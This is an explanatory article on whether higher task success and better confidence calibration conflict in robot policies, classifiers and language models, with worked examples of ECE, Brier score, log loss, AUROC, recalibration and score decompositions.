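# Do better task performance and better confidence calibration conflict in neural policies and classifiers?

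## What calibration is, and what a conflict with performance would mean

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it succeeds. Suppose a robot arm reports 90% confidence before each attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, and over many attempts it succeeds 75% of the time. The robot is fairly good at the task, but its reported confidence is 15 percentage points too high. Someone who relies on it will expect one failure in ten attempts, when the actual rate is one in four.

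Engineers could raise the 75%, or they could make the reported number match actual outcomes more closely. Researchers disagree about whether these two improvements interfere with each other in image classifiers and language models as well as in robots. They disagree partly because people use "conflict" to mean several different things.

### The terms

A policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. A classifier is a policy that takes only one step, choosing a label for an image. A language model that writes an answer piece by piece is also a policy. A trial is one attempt at the task, whether that means running a robot episode, answering a question or labeling an image. The success rate is the share of trials in which the system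 succeeds at the task, and for classifiers it is usually called accuracy.

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that we read as the system's probability of succeeding on a given trial. Nothing guarantees that a number coming out of a neural network deserves that reading. Write $C$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Perfect calibration then means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

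If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) applies the same condition to whole robot episodes.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), an article on medical risk models, distinguishes four levels of calibration, from weaker to stronger. The weakest, mean calibration, only compares the average prediction with the overall rate of the event, and the bottle robot fails even this (0.90 against 0.75). The formula above is the article's "moderate" level. A robot that reports 1.0 on a random half of its attempts and 0.5 on the other half, and succeeds 75% of the time in both halves, has mean calibration but does not satisfy the formula.

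Discrimination is how well confidence separates successful trials from failed ones. The bottle robot has none, since it reports the same number every time. If it reported 0.75 every time instead, it would be a base-rate predictor, a forecaster that gives every trial the overall success rate. Its calibration would be perfect, but it still wouldn't help in deciding which attempts to stop. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) noted of rain forecasts that a good match between forecast and frequency is not enough to show that the forecasts are useful.

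### Scoring a set of trials

Here are ten invented trials from a second robot, which varies its confidence. I have sorted them from most to least confident.

| Trial | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |
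| 8 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate over groups of trials with similar confidence. With $N$ trials in $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the formula is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

To compute ECE, we split the table into the top five and bottom five trials. The top five have an average confidence of 0.90 and a success rate of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. The bottom five have an average confidence of 0.60 and a success rate of 0.40, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the trials, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

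The choice of groups affects the ECE. Five groups of two, taken in the table's order, give an ECE of 0.27 for the same ten trials. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into 15 intervals of equal width. Zollo and Zemel use 12 groups with equal numbers of trials, and they also report a version that squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root of the average. Another variant, positive calibration error, counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds the success rate, so it measures only overconfidence.

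The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

The last column of the table adds up to 2.105, so the score is about 0.21. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ranged from 0 to 2 and gave values twice as large as today's. His worked example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, which is 0.095 on the modern scale.

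Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report something other than what they believed, a property now called propriety. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes. For example, the bottle robot's true chance of success is 0.75. If it reports 0.75, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875. If it reports 0.9 or 0.6, the expected score is 0.21. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the expected score would be 0.375 for reporting 0.75 but only 0.25 for reporting 1.0. That rule is improper because the robot would get a better score by claiming certainty.

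Log loss, also known as negative log-likelihood, is another proper rule:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

The table's log loss is about 0.62 with natural logarithms. Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in penalising confident failures more heavily. A failure at confidence 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. As confidence approaches 1, the Brier penalty for a failure approaches 1, while the log penalty grows without limit. For a classifier with many labels, log loss usually uses the probability the classifier gave the correct label, even if it picked another. This is the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise in training.

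None of these three isolates discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The medical review *Perioperative risk scores* explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table has six successes and four failures, which gives 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 19 of these pairs, counting a tie as half, so AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

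AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every number in the second column leaves it at 0.79 but changes the calibration a great deal. Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, describe AUROC as insensitive to systematic errors in calibration for this reason, and recommend always reporting discrimination and calibration together.

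A base-rate predictor that reported 0.6 on all ten rows would have an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.24, a log loss of 0.67 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its ECE would be better than the second robot's, but it would be worse on the other three metrics. The Brier score and log loss mix calibration with discrimination and also depend on the success rate, so two policies can differ in score without differing in calibration.

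### Where the confidence comes from

A policy does not come with a single built-in confidence. Researchers have to extract one, and they do it in several ways.

One way to measure confidence is to use the probability that the network assigned to its output. Language models and many VLAs produce their outputs as small units called tokens, each with a probability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common choice for language models, which is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the tokens that make up one robot action, and mostly use the value before the first move. The two methods can give very different results. For a hundred tokens with probability 0.99 each, the product is 0.37 and the average is 0.99. A robot's token probabilities also describe its next action, not the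 whole task, so a robot that has just knocked the bottle over can assign a probability near 1 to its next motion when the attempt has already failed.

Another way is to have the model state a number, which the literature calls verbalized confidence. The model usually gives the number after its answer. *Position* (2026) also considers asking for it before the model attempts the question, which is the closest language-model parallel to the robot's report. Verbalized confidence can overlap with token probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a hybrid in which the model expresses its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Each digit stands for a confidence value (7 stands for 0.75), and the final confidence is the average of all ten values, weighted by the probability the model gives to each digit.

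Agreement among samples is a third source of confidence. If a model answers the same question ten times and eight answers match, its confidence in that answer is 0.8. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers when asked repeatedly. This method requires extra sampling, and a robot can't put the bottle on the rack ten times before deciding whether to try. As a partial substitute, Zollo and Zemel rephrase the instruction, collect a confidence for each wording and average them, while the robot acts only on the original instruction.

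Finally, a separate model can estimate the chance of success from the policy's inputs, outputs or internal activations. SAFE, a failure detector for robots, does this using a VLA's internal representations.

Two of these methods can give very different calibration for the same policy. Saying "the model is overconfident" therefore describes the policy in combination with the method used to read confidence from it.

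### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the confidences after training without changing the answers or actions. Engineers compare confidence with outcome on trials held out from training, then fit a simple correction.

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each label $k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by one positive number $T$:

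$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With logits 4, 2 and 1, the top label has probability 0.84 at $T = 1$ and 0.63 at $T = 2$. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order, so the top label and the accuracy cannot change. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimises log loss on the held-out set.

Platt scaling suits outcomes that are simply yes or no. It passes a score $s$ through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers:

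$$\tilde{c} = \sigma(as + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The score can be a logit, as in Guo and colleagues, or the confidence itself, as in Zollo and Zemel. For the bottle robot, any $a$ and $b$ with $0.9a + b \approx 1.10$ turn the reported confidence of 0.9 into 0.75. ECE falls from 0.15 to zero, while the arm's movements and success rate stay the same. AUROC stays at 0.5, because Platt scaling cannot separate trials that had the same reported confidence. The fitted $a$ and $b$ may no longer be right under distribution shift, when the trials in use differ from the held-out trials.

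### Four claims under one word

When researchers write that performance and calibration conflict, they may mean any of these:

1. Better models tend to be worse calibrated.
2. Calibration worsens as one model trains towards higher success.
3. Adding a calibration objective to training lowers success.
4. No model can have both high success and good calibration.

Claim 1 is about a population of models. Zollo and Zemel trace its influence in deep learning to Guo and colleagues, who argued that modern networks are poorly calibrated. This suggested to many readers that gains in accuracy had made calibration worse. Testing the claim requires running many trained models on the same trials, extracting confidence from each in the same way, and checking whether the more successful models have larger calibration error. One accurate and well-calibrated model would not refute the claim, because it describes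 a tendency. Even a correlation would not show that success causes miscalibration, because better models also tend to differ in size, data and training method.

For claim 2, researchers save the model at intervals during one training run, test every saved version on the same trials, and plot success and calibration side by side. If calibration deteriorates only after success has stopped rising, the problem is further training rather than higher success. Ma and colleagues make a version of this claim about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model trains on rewards from an automatic check of its answers. They also warn that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, so the choice of measure can hide the effect.

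Testing Claim 3 requires an experiment with two arms. Both train the same model on the same data for the same time, but one adds a term that rewards calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a typical term, and *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same idea. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between confidence and outcome. A correct answer at confidence 0.9 then earns 0.99, a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 0.1 earns −0.01. If success is lower in the arm with the extra term, and stays lower across repeated runs and different weights on the term, the claim holds for that objective. Ma and colleagues call this pattern an "accuracy-calibration tradeoff". A fair test would include a third arm, ordinary training followed by recalibration, because a drop in success matters much less if engineers can avoid it by adjusting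 the confidences afterwards.

Claim 4 is different because it says that something cannot exist. Establishing it would take a proof with stated assumptions, however many models had disappointed. One counterexample would refute it. If "good calibration" means calibration alone, the bottle robot already counts against the claim, since any policy can report its own success rate and be perfectly calibrated on the trials that rate describes. The more interesting version says that no model can combine high success, calibration and discrimination. The "fundamental gradient conflict" that Ma and colleagues describe does not imply claim 4, because a gradient is the direction of one small training step. Two goals can require opposite changes to a model at some point in training even if a model that satisfies both exists.

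## Why one model can be both accurate and calibrated

Claim 4 says that no model can have both high success and good calibration, and a short argument refutes it. Take any policy and any confidence $C$ that comes with it, and let

$$r(c) = P(Y=1 \mid C=c)$$

be the true success rate on trials with confidence $c$. Now report $r(c)$ wherever the policy used to report $c$, and change nothing else. On trials where the new number is 0.7, the policy succeeds 70% of the time, because every old confidence that maps to 0.7 had that success rate. The new confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated. The arm moves exactly as it did before, so it succeeds just as often. Whatever success rate a policy can reach, a calibrated policy can reach it too.

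This only shows that the calibrated version exists. To find it, engineers have to estimate $r$ from a limited number of held-out trials, and $r$ can change under distribution shift. But good task performance causes neither problem.

A classifier picks the label with the highest probability, so changing the probabilities might change the pick. Temperature scaling avoids this by keeping the labels in the same order of probability. A complete correction would replace each set of label probabilities with the actual label frequencies among the inputs that received it. This can change the pick, but only to a label that is right more often on those inputs. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 on a group of images, but 40% of them show cats and 60% show dogs. The corrected probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the pick changes to "dog" and accuracy on the group rises from 40% to 60%.

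In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a language model trained by reinforcement learning answered 63.0% of a set of multi-step questions correctly, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.37. The researchers then trained a second model to predict whether each answer was right. Using its predictions as the confidence scores lowered ECE to 0.07, while the answers and their accuracy stayed the same.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) makes a counterclaim, describing a "non-calibratable regime" in which a language model is too accurate to be perfectly calibrated. For multiple-choice questions, the paper defines a critical threshold as the accuracy of the best model with zero ECE. By definition, any model above the threshold has some calibration error. But if a model has 70% accuracy, its fully corrected version has zero ECE and at least 70%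 accuracy, so the threshold cannot be 60%. The regime can contain models only if the family under comparison leaves out their corrected versions, perhaps because the network has to express confidence through its own answer probabilities and cannot compute the correction. The threshold is therefore a limit on a particular family of models, and Xiao and colleagues expect it to move as architectures improve.

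### What recalibration changes in the Brier score

The Brier score splits into parts, and recalibration acts on only one of them. To see this, insert $r(C)$ between the confidence and the outcome:

$$E[(C-Y)^2] = E[(C-r(C))^2] + E[(r(C)-Y)^2].$$

Expanding the square also gives a cross term, but it is zero, because $r(C)-Y$ averages to zero among trials with the same confidence. The same step works for a forecaster that always reports the overall success rate $s$:

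$$s(1-s) = E[(s-Y)^2] = E[(s-r(C))^2] + E[(r(C)-Y)^2].$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E[(C-r(C))^2]}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{E[(r(C)-s)^2]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{s(1-s)}_{\text{base-rate variance}}.$$

This is Murphy's decomposition, from *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which calls the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution measures how widely the confidence groups' success rates vary around the overall rate, so it is a form of discrimination. An older version combines the last two terms into refinement error, the loss that remains once the confidences are calibrated. *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1982) uses refinement to compare well-calibrated forecasters. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008)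 extends the decomposition to every proper scoring rule, including log loss.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on half of them and succeeds on 80% of those. On the other half it reports 0.6 and succeeds on 40%. The table compares the robot's confidences with two sets of replacement confidences for the same attempts.

| Reported confidence | Success rate | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate variance | Brier |
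|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 60% | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (recalibrated) | 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 always (base rate) | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* calculates each term as the difference between two of these three forecasts' scores. Calibration error is the original score minus the recalibrated score (0.225 − 0.20), and resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score (0.24 − 0.20).

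A predictor that always reports its base rate of success is perfectly calibrated, even if it has no skill at the task. Examples are a robot that succeeds once in twenty attempts and always reports 0.05, and a student who guesses on four-option questions and claims 25% confidence. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration is the wrong test of a forecaster's expertise, since anyone can make the calibration score as small as they like. They recommend the Brier score, and they give a procedure that corrects a forecaster's calibration as the outcomes come in, without losing the expertise in the original forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) constructs a calibrated forecast that preserves that expertise under the Brier score but not under another proper scoring rule.

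Recalibration also cannot reduce refinement error if it uses only the reported confidence, which is why the bottle robot's AUROC stayed at 0.5. It can increase that error, for example by replacing both 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.6. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, uses this general result and therefore judges a method by how much it improves calibration while preserving refinement. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that a calibration curve cannot show the information lost when a model compresses its input into a single score. To recover that information, the confidence estimator needs access to more than the score. The second model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* took the question and the worked answer as input, and it both raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.66 and reduced ECE.

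Small samples make recalibration look more effective than it is. Applied to the ten trials tabulated earlier, with one group for each distinct confidence, the decomposition gives a calibration error of 0.11 and suggests that recalibration could cut the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.10. But each group holds only one or two trials, so the fifth trial would get a confidence of 1.0 based on a single success. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the decomposition of a finite sample overstates what recalibration can achieve, and it recommends better estimators.

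### When ordinary training produces calibration

The argument so far relies on someone correcting the confidences after training. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) asked when training alone produces calibration, in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They study a predictor $f$ that gives each input $x$ a probability $f(x)$ that its label $y$ is 1. The true probabilities are both calibrated and as accurate as possible, so a perfect learner would face no conflict. Real networks fall well short of the true probabilities, yet many are well calibrated.

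Their explanation uses a weaker condition than finding the best possible predictor. Let $\kappa$ be a post-processing function, which takes the predicted probability and returns another one. Błasiok and colleagues allow only gentle corrections, where the adjustment $\kappa(v)-v$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than the prediction $v$ changes. The post-processing gap is the most that such a correction can reduce the squared loss:

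$$\text{pGap}(f) = E[(y-f(x))^2] - \inf_{\kappa} E[(y-\kappa(f(x)))^2].$$

A predictor is locally optimal in this sense when this gap is close to zero. It may still be far from the best predictor, because a different network that used more of the input could have a much lower loss.

They measure calibration with smooth calibration error, which avoids the groups in ECE:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta} E[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))],$$

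where $\eta$ ranges over 1-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1. We can think of $\eta$ as a set of weights chosen to expose errors, positive where the predictor is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. The Lipschitz condition stops the weights from jumping between nearly equal predictions. Their main theorem connects the two quantities:

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \le \text{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\text{smCE}(f).$$

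The left inequality means that local optimality implies calibration. Suppose the calibration error measured with some $\eta$ is $\beta = E[(y-f(x))\eta(f(x))]$. Moving every prediction by $\beta\eta(f(x))$, and clipping the result to stay between 0 and 1, changes the squared loss by at most $-2\beta^2 + \beta^2 E[\eta(f(x))^2]$. Since $\eta^2$ is at most 1, the loss falls by at least $\beta^2$. So if no gentle correction lowers the loss by much, $\beta$ must be small for every $\eta$.

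The right-hand inequality gives the converse, that no gentle correction can lower the loss of a nearly calibrated predictor by much. A correction that moves each prediction by $\eta(f(x))$ lowers the loss by $2E[(y-f(x))\eta(f(x))] - E[\eta(f(x))^2]$, which is at most twice the smooth calibration error.

For the robot with confidences 0.9 and 0.6, let the label be success. The robot is overconfident by 0.1 on the half of its attempts with confidence 0.9 and by 0.2 on the half with confidence 0.6, so weights of −1 everywhere give a smooth calibration error of 0.15. Recalibrating the confidences to 0.8 and 0.4 is a gentle enough correction to count, so the post-processing gap is 0.025, which is within the theorem's bounds of 0.0225 and 0.30.

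For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result with the corrections applied to the logits. A neural network can implement such a correction with a few extra layers before the output. They argue heuristically that if a correction would noticeably lower the loss, further training of a deep network should find it, or the engineers would have added the layers themselves. They also prove a bound for an idealised procedure that minimises squared loss plus $\lambda$ times the model's complexity. If the model family includes every gentle correction of its members, and each correction adds at most 1 to complexity, the resulting model's smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 0.1 when $\lambda = 0.01$.

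Training can fail to meet the condition in at least two ways. One is that the model family is too rigid. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, half the inputs have label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve, which slopes through the middle stretch where the true probability is constant, so it is badly miscalibrated. It could instead predict 0.5 everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss. Accuracy doesn't cause the miscalibration, since the true three-level curve is perfectly calibrated and is right 75% of the time, the same as choosing the label by the sign of the input.

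The second way is a difference between training data and new data. The theorem requires the loss on new data to be locally optimal, but training only reduces the loss on data the network has seen. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why the older image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were overconfident. Those networks fit small datasets almost perfectly, so a correction could lower their test loss even when it would not lower their training loss. The difference between training and test loss is much smaller for networks trained on very large datasets. Their explanation is plausible, but Błasiok and colleagues say they cannot prove that standard training on natural data produces calibration.

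*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the equivalence to language models: a model is calibrated exactly when a matching family of small changes cannot reduce its loss. This condition has to hold on each test set separately, so a model that is locally optimal on its training text as a whole could still be miscalibrated on arithmetic questions.

None of this covers a model trained only on whether its answers are correct, because that reward is not a proper loss for its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves what happens if the reward also subtracts the Brier penalty. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being correct. The best confidence to report is $p$, and the expected reward is then

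$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This increases with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. The result depends on the penalty being bounded. If log loss replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving the wrong answer. The theorem describes the best possible response to the reward, which training may not find.

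### Stopping for refinement, then calibrating

Even if one model can be both accurate and calibrated, the two properties may not peak at the same time in training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked the two parts of an image classifier's cross-entropy loss, calibration error and refinement error, and found that they reached their lowest points at different times. In the scenario they consider typical of deep learning, the network learns to separate its training images well and raises its confidence to match. It is then overconfident on new images, although it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart.

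Engineers often stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so the stopping point is a compromise that may minimize neither. Berta and colleagues prove that refinement error equals the lowest loss that any post-processing of the predictions can reach. They therefore fit a temperature after each pass through the data, measure the held-out loss with that temperature applied, and keep the version of the network with the lowest result, which they then recalibrate. In their image experiments, this gave lower test loss than the usual stopping rule followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, while results on small ones were noisier.

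A simple model shows why accuracy and calibration can peak at different points. Berta and colleagues take two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves of the same shape, and a linear classifier with weights $w$. The error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $a$ measures how well the direction of $w$ separates the classes and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The length of $w$, measured relative to the spread of the inputs, sets how extreme the probabilities are. The classifier is calibrated when this length equals $a$. If $a = 2$, the error rate is about 16% at any length. At length 4 the classifier is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 corrects this without changing any answers. Training does not force the length to match $a$. For logistic regression in this setting, Berta and colleagues find that calibration error and refinement error are minimised at different regularisation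 strengths (the penalty on large weights).

So claim 2 can be true of a training run although claim 4 is false.

### The probability of an action and the probability of success

The probability a classifier assigns to a label is also its estimate of the chance that answering with that label will succeed. If it assigns 0.8 to "cat", it estimates an 80% chance that the image shows a cat, and the answer "cat" is correct exactly when the image shows one. Training on labels can therefore calibrate the classifier's confidence.

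Robot policies lack this connection. After observing $o$, a policy gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(a \mid o)$. The probability of success is a different quantity, $P(Y=1 \mid o, a)$, and either can be high while the other is low.

Suppose a robot can pick up a mug by the handle or by the rim, and each grasp succeeds 95% of the time. Its policy gives each grasp probability 0.5 because both are equally good. Reading that 0.5 as confidence that the grasp will succeed makes the robot look underconfident by 45 percentage points. Temperature scaling can't close this gap, because two equal logits stay equal after division by any temperature.

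Now suppose the robot faces a slippery jar, and its policy gives probability 1 to a grasp that succeeds 60% of the time. If we read that probability as a confidence, it is 40 points too high. But if every other grasp is worse, the policy already chooses the best one. A policy trained to maximise success should put all its probability on the best action, whether that action works 60% or 99% of the time.

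If the robot meets the mug and the jar equally often, its average confidence is 0.75 and its success rate is 77.5%, so it looks well calibrated on average. But its ECE is 0.425, and its confidence ranks the two situations in the wrong order. The argument from recalibration still applies. If we report 0.95 wherever the action probability is 0.5 and 0.60 wherever it is 1, both situations are calibrated. Platt scaling can learn this map, but only with a negative slope ($a \approx -5.1$, $b \approx 5.5$), so a higher action probability now gives a lower confidence.

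Forcing the action probabilities themselves to match success rates could make the policy succeed less often. To be calibrated on the jar, the policy would have to lower the probability of its best grasp from 1 to 0.6 and give the remaining 0.4 to another action. If that action works 30% of the time and the robot samples its actions at random with these probabilities, its success rate falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 48%. This conflict arises because the policy uses the same numbers both to choose actions and to report confidence. If the robot always takes its most probable action, as the policies in Zollo and Zemel's study do, the success rate stays at 60%.

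A robot policy trained by imitation can be perfectly calibrated about what human demonstrators would do and still badly calibrated about whether its actions will succeed. The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues does not rule this out. If demonstrators take the mug by the handle half the time, 0.5 is the correct probability that a demonstrator would do so, whatever the chance that the grasp succeeds. Language models have a milder form of this problem when they split probability between two wordings of the same correct answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* addresses it by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring calibration.

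Action probability can still help predict success. Zollo and Zemel argue that in a familiar situation, a robot tends to give its chosen action a high probability and to complete the task, while a low probability can indicate ambiguity or distribution shift. They treat this link as a hypothesis to test, because training does not guarantee it. The alternative is to estimate success separately, for example with a value function, which predicts future reward. *VLAConf* (2026) derives its confidence from a robot policy's internal features and calibrates it on recorded outcomes of attempts. It keeps those features frozen, so fitting the confidence does not change how the robot acts.

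## How calibration scores move with the success rate by arithmetic

Researchers usually test claims 1 and 2 by plotting a calibration score against the success rate. These plots are easy to misread because most calibration scores depend partly on the success rate. As a policy gets better at its task, its calibration score can change even if its confidence is no more informative than before.

The table gives four examples at different success rates $p$. Within each row, the policy reports the same confidence on every trial, so AUROC is always 0.5.

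| Policy and score | $p=0.50$ | $p=0.85$ | $p=0.90$ | $p=0.97$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 1.0: ECE | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Always reports 0.85: ECE | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Always reports $p$: Brier score | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Always reports $p$: average ECE measured on 500 trials in 12 groups | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.021 |

Someone who plotted the first, third or fourth row would conclude that better policies are better calibrated. The second row could support that conclusion or the opposite one, depending on which policies were sampled.

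### Constant confidence

If a policy always reports a confidence of 1.0 and succeeds at rate $p$, its ECE is $1-p$, so each percentage point gained in success rate lowers ECE by one point. Its Brier score is also $1-p$, because each failure scores 1 and each success scores 0. The improvement is real in one sense, since 1.0 is closer to the true success rate when that rate is 97% than when it is 50%. But the policy's confidence still doesn't help predict which attempts will fail, because it is the same for all of them.

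Zollo and Zemel compared several ways of combining the token probabilities in a robot's action into a confidence score. When they used the highest probability, the ECE and Brier score were close to the failure rate, which is what both would equal if the confidence were always 100%. OpenVLA, one of their four robot models, failed on 25% of trials on average across four sets of tasks, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.251. UniVLA failed on 4.4% and scored 0.049 and 0.046. By ECE, UniVLA looks five times better calibrated, mostly because it fails less often.

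For UniVLA, this rule even gave a lower ECE than averaging the token probabilities (0.049 against 0.123), but log loss, which penalises confident failures heavily, rose from 0.276 to 0.589.

A policy that always reports a confidence of 0.85 and has a success rate of $p$ has an ECE of $|0.85-p|$, which falls until $p$ reaches 0.85 and then rises. Among such policies, the correlation between success rate and ECE is −1 if the success rates are between 0.50 and 0.85, and +1 if they are between 0.85 and 0.97. Five policies with success rates of 0.73, 0.79, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.97 have ECEs of 0.12, 0.06, 0, 0.06 and 0.12, so the correlation across them is zero.

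In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ranked by accuracy image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy correlated strongly with ECE among the top 1,000, but the correlation disappeared when they included weaker networks, such as those in the top 4,000. A V-shaped relationship between accuracy and ECE could produce this result, but so could differences in the networks' architecture and confidence.

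A simple check is to report the gap between mean confidence and mean success:

$$\text{mean gap} = \bar{c} - \bar{y}.$$

Keeping the sign of the gap (confidence minus success) helps show when confidence stayed constant while success changed. For the policy that always reports 0.85, the gap falls from +0.35 at 50% success to −0.12 at 97%. Plotted against success, it forms a straight line with a slope of −1, as it does whenever confidence is constant.

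ECE can't be smaller than the absolute value of the mean gap, $|\bar{c}-\bar{y}|$. Overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another when we average the signed gaps, but not when we average their absolute values, as ECE does. For the robot in the ten-trial table, the mean gap is 0.15, which equals its ECE with two groups and is well below its ECE with five.

Zollo and Zemel use this idea in a further control. For each combination of robot model and task set, they replace every confidence with that combination's mean confidence and recompute the scores. This keeps the mean gap and the success rate but removes all variation in confidence between trials, so any difference from the original scores must come from that variation.

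The comparison is lopsided for ECE. The constant version's ECE is exactly $|\bar{c}-\bar{y}|$, so the original can only tie or do worse, even when its varying confidences are useful. Zollo and Zemel therefore rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss here. For the Brier score, expanding the squares gives

$$\text{Brier}(c)-\text{Brier}(\bar{c}) = \text{Var}(c) - 2\,\text{Cov}(c,y).$$

Varying the confidence across trials improves the Brier score only if the covariance of confidence with the outcome is more than half the variance of confidence. For the ten-trial robot, the variance is 0.028 and the covariance is 0.04, so varying the confidence changed the score by 0.028 − 2 × 0.04 = −0.052. The score was 0.21, compared with the 0.26 that constant confidence would have given.

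### The Brier score and easy tasks

A predictor that always forecasts the success rate $p$ has a Brier score equal to the variance of the outcomes, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% success and 0.09 at 90%. Outcomes are easier to forecast when nearly all of them are the same. The predictor's log loss also falls, from 0.69 at 50% success to 0.13 at 97%.

On hard tasks, raising the success rate can instead worsen the Brier score. A base-rate predictor also scores 0.09 for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, but its score rises to 0.25 when the policy succeeds 50% of the time.

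The usual remedy is to measure skill relative to the base-rate predictor:

$$\text{Brier skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{calibration error}}{p(1-p)}.$$

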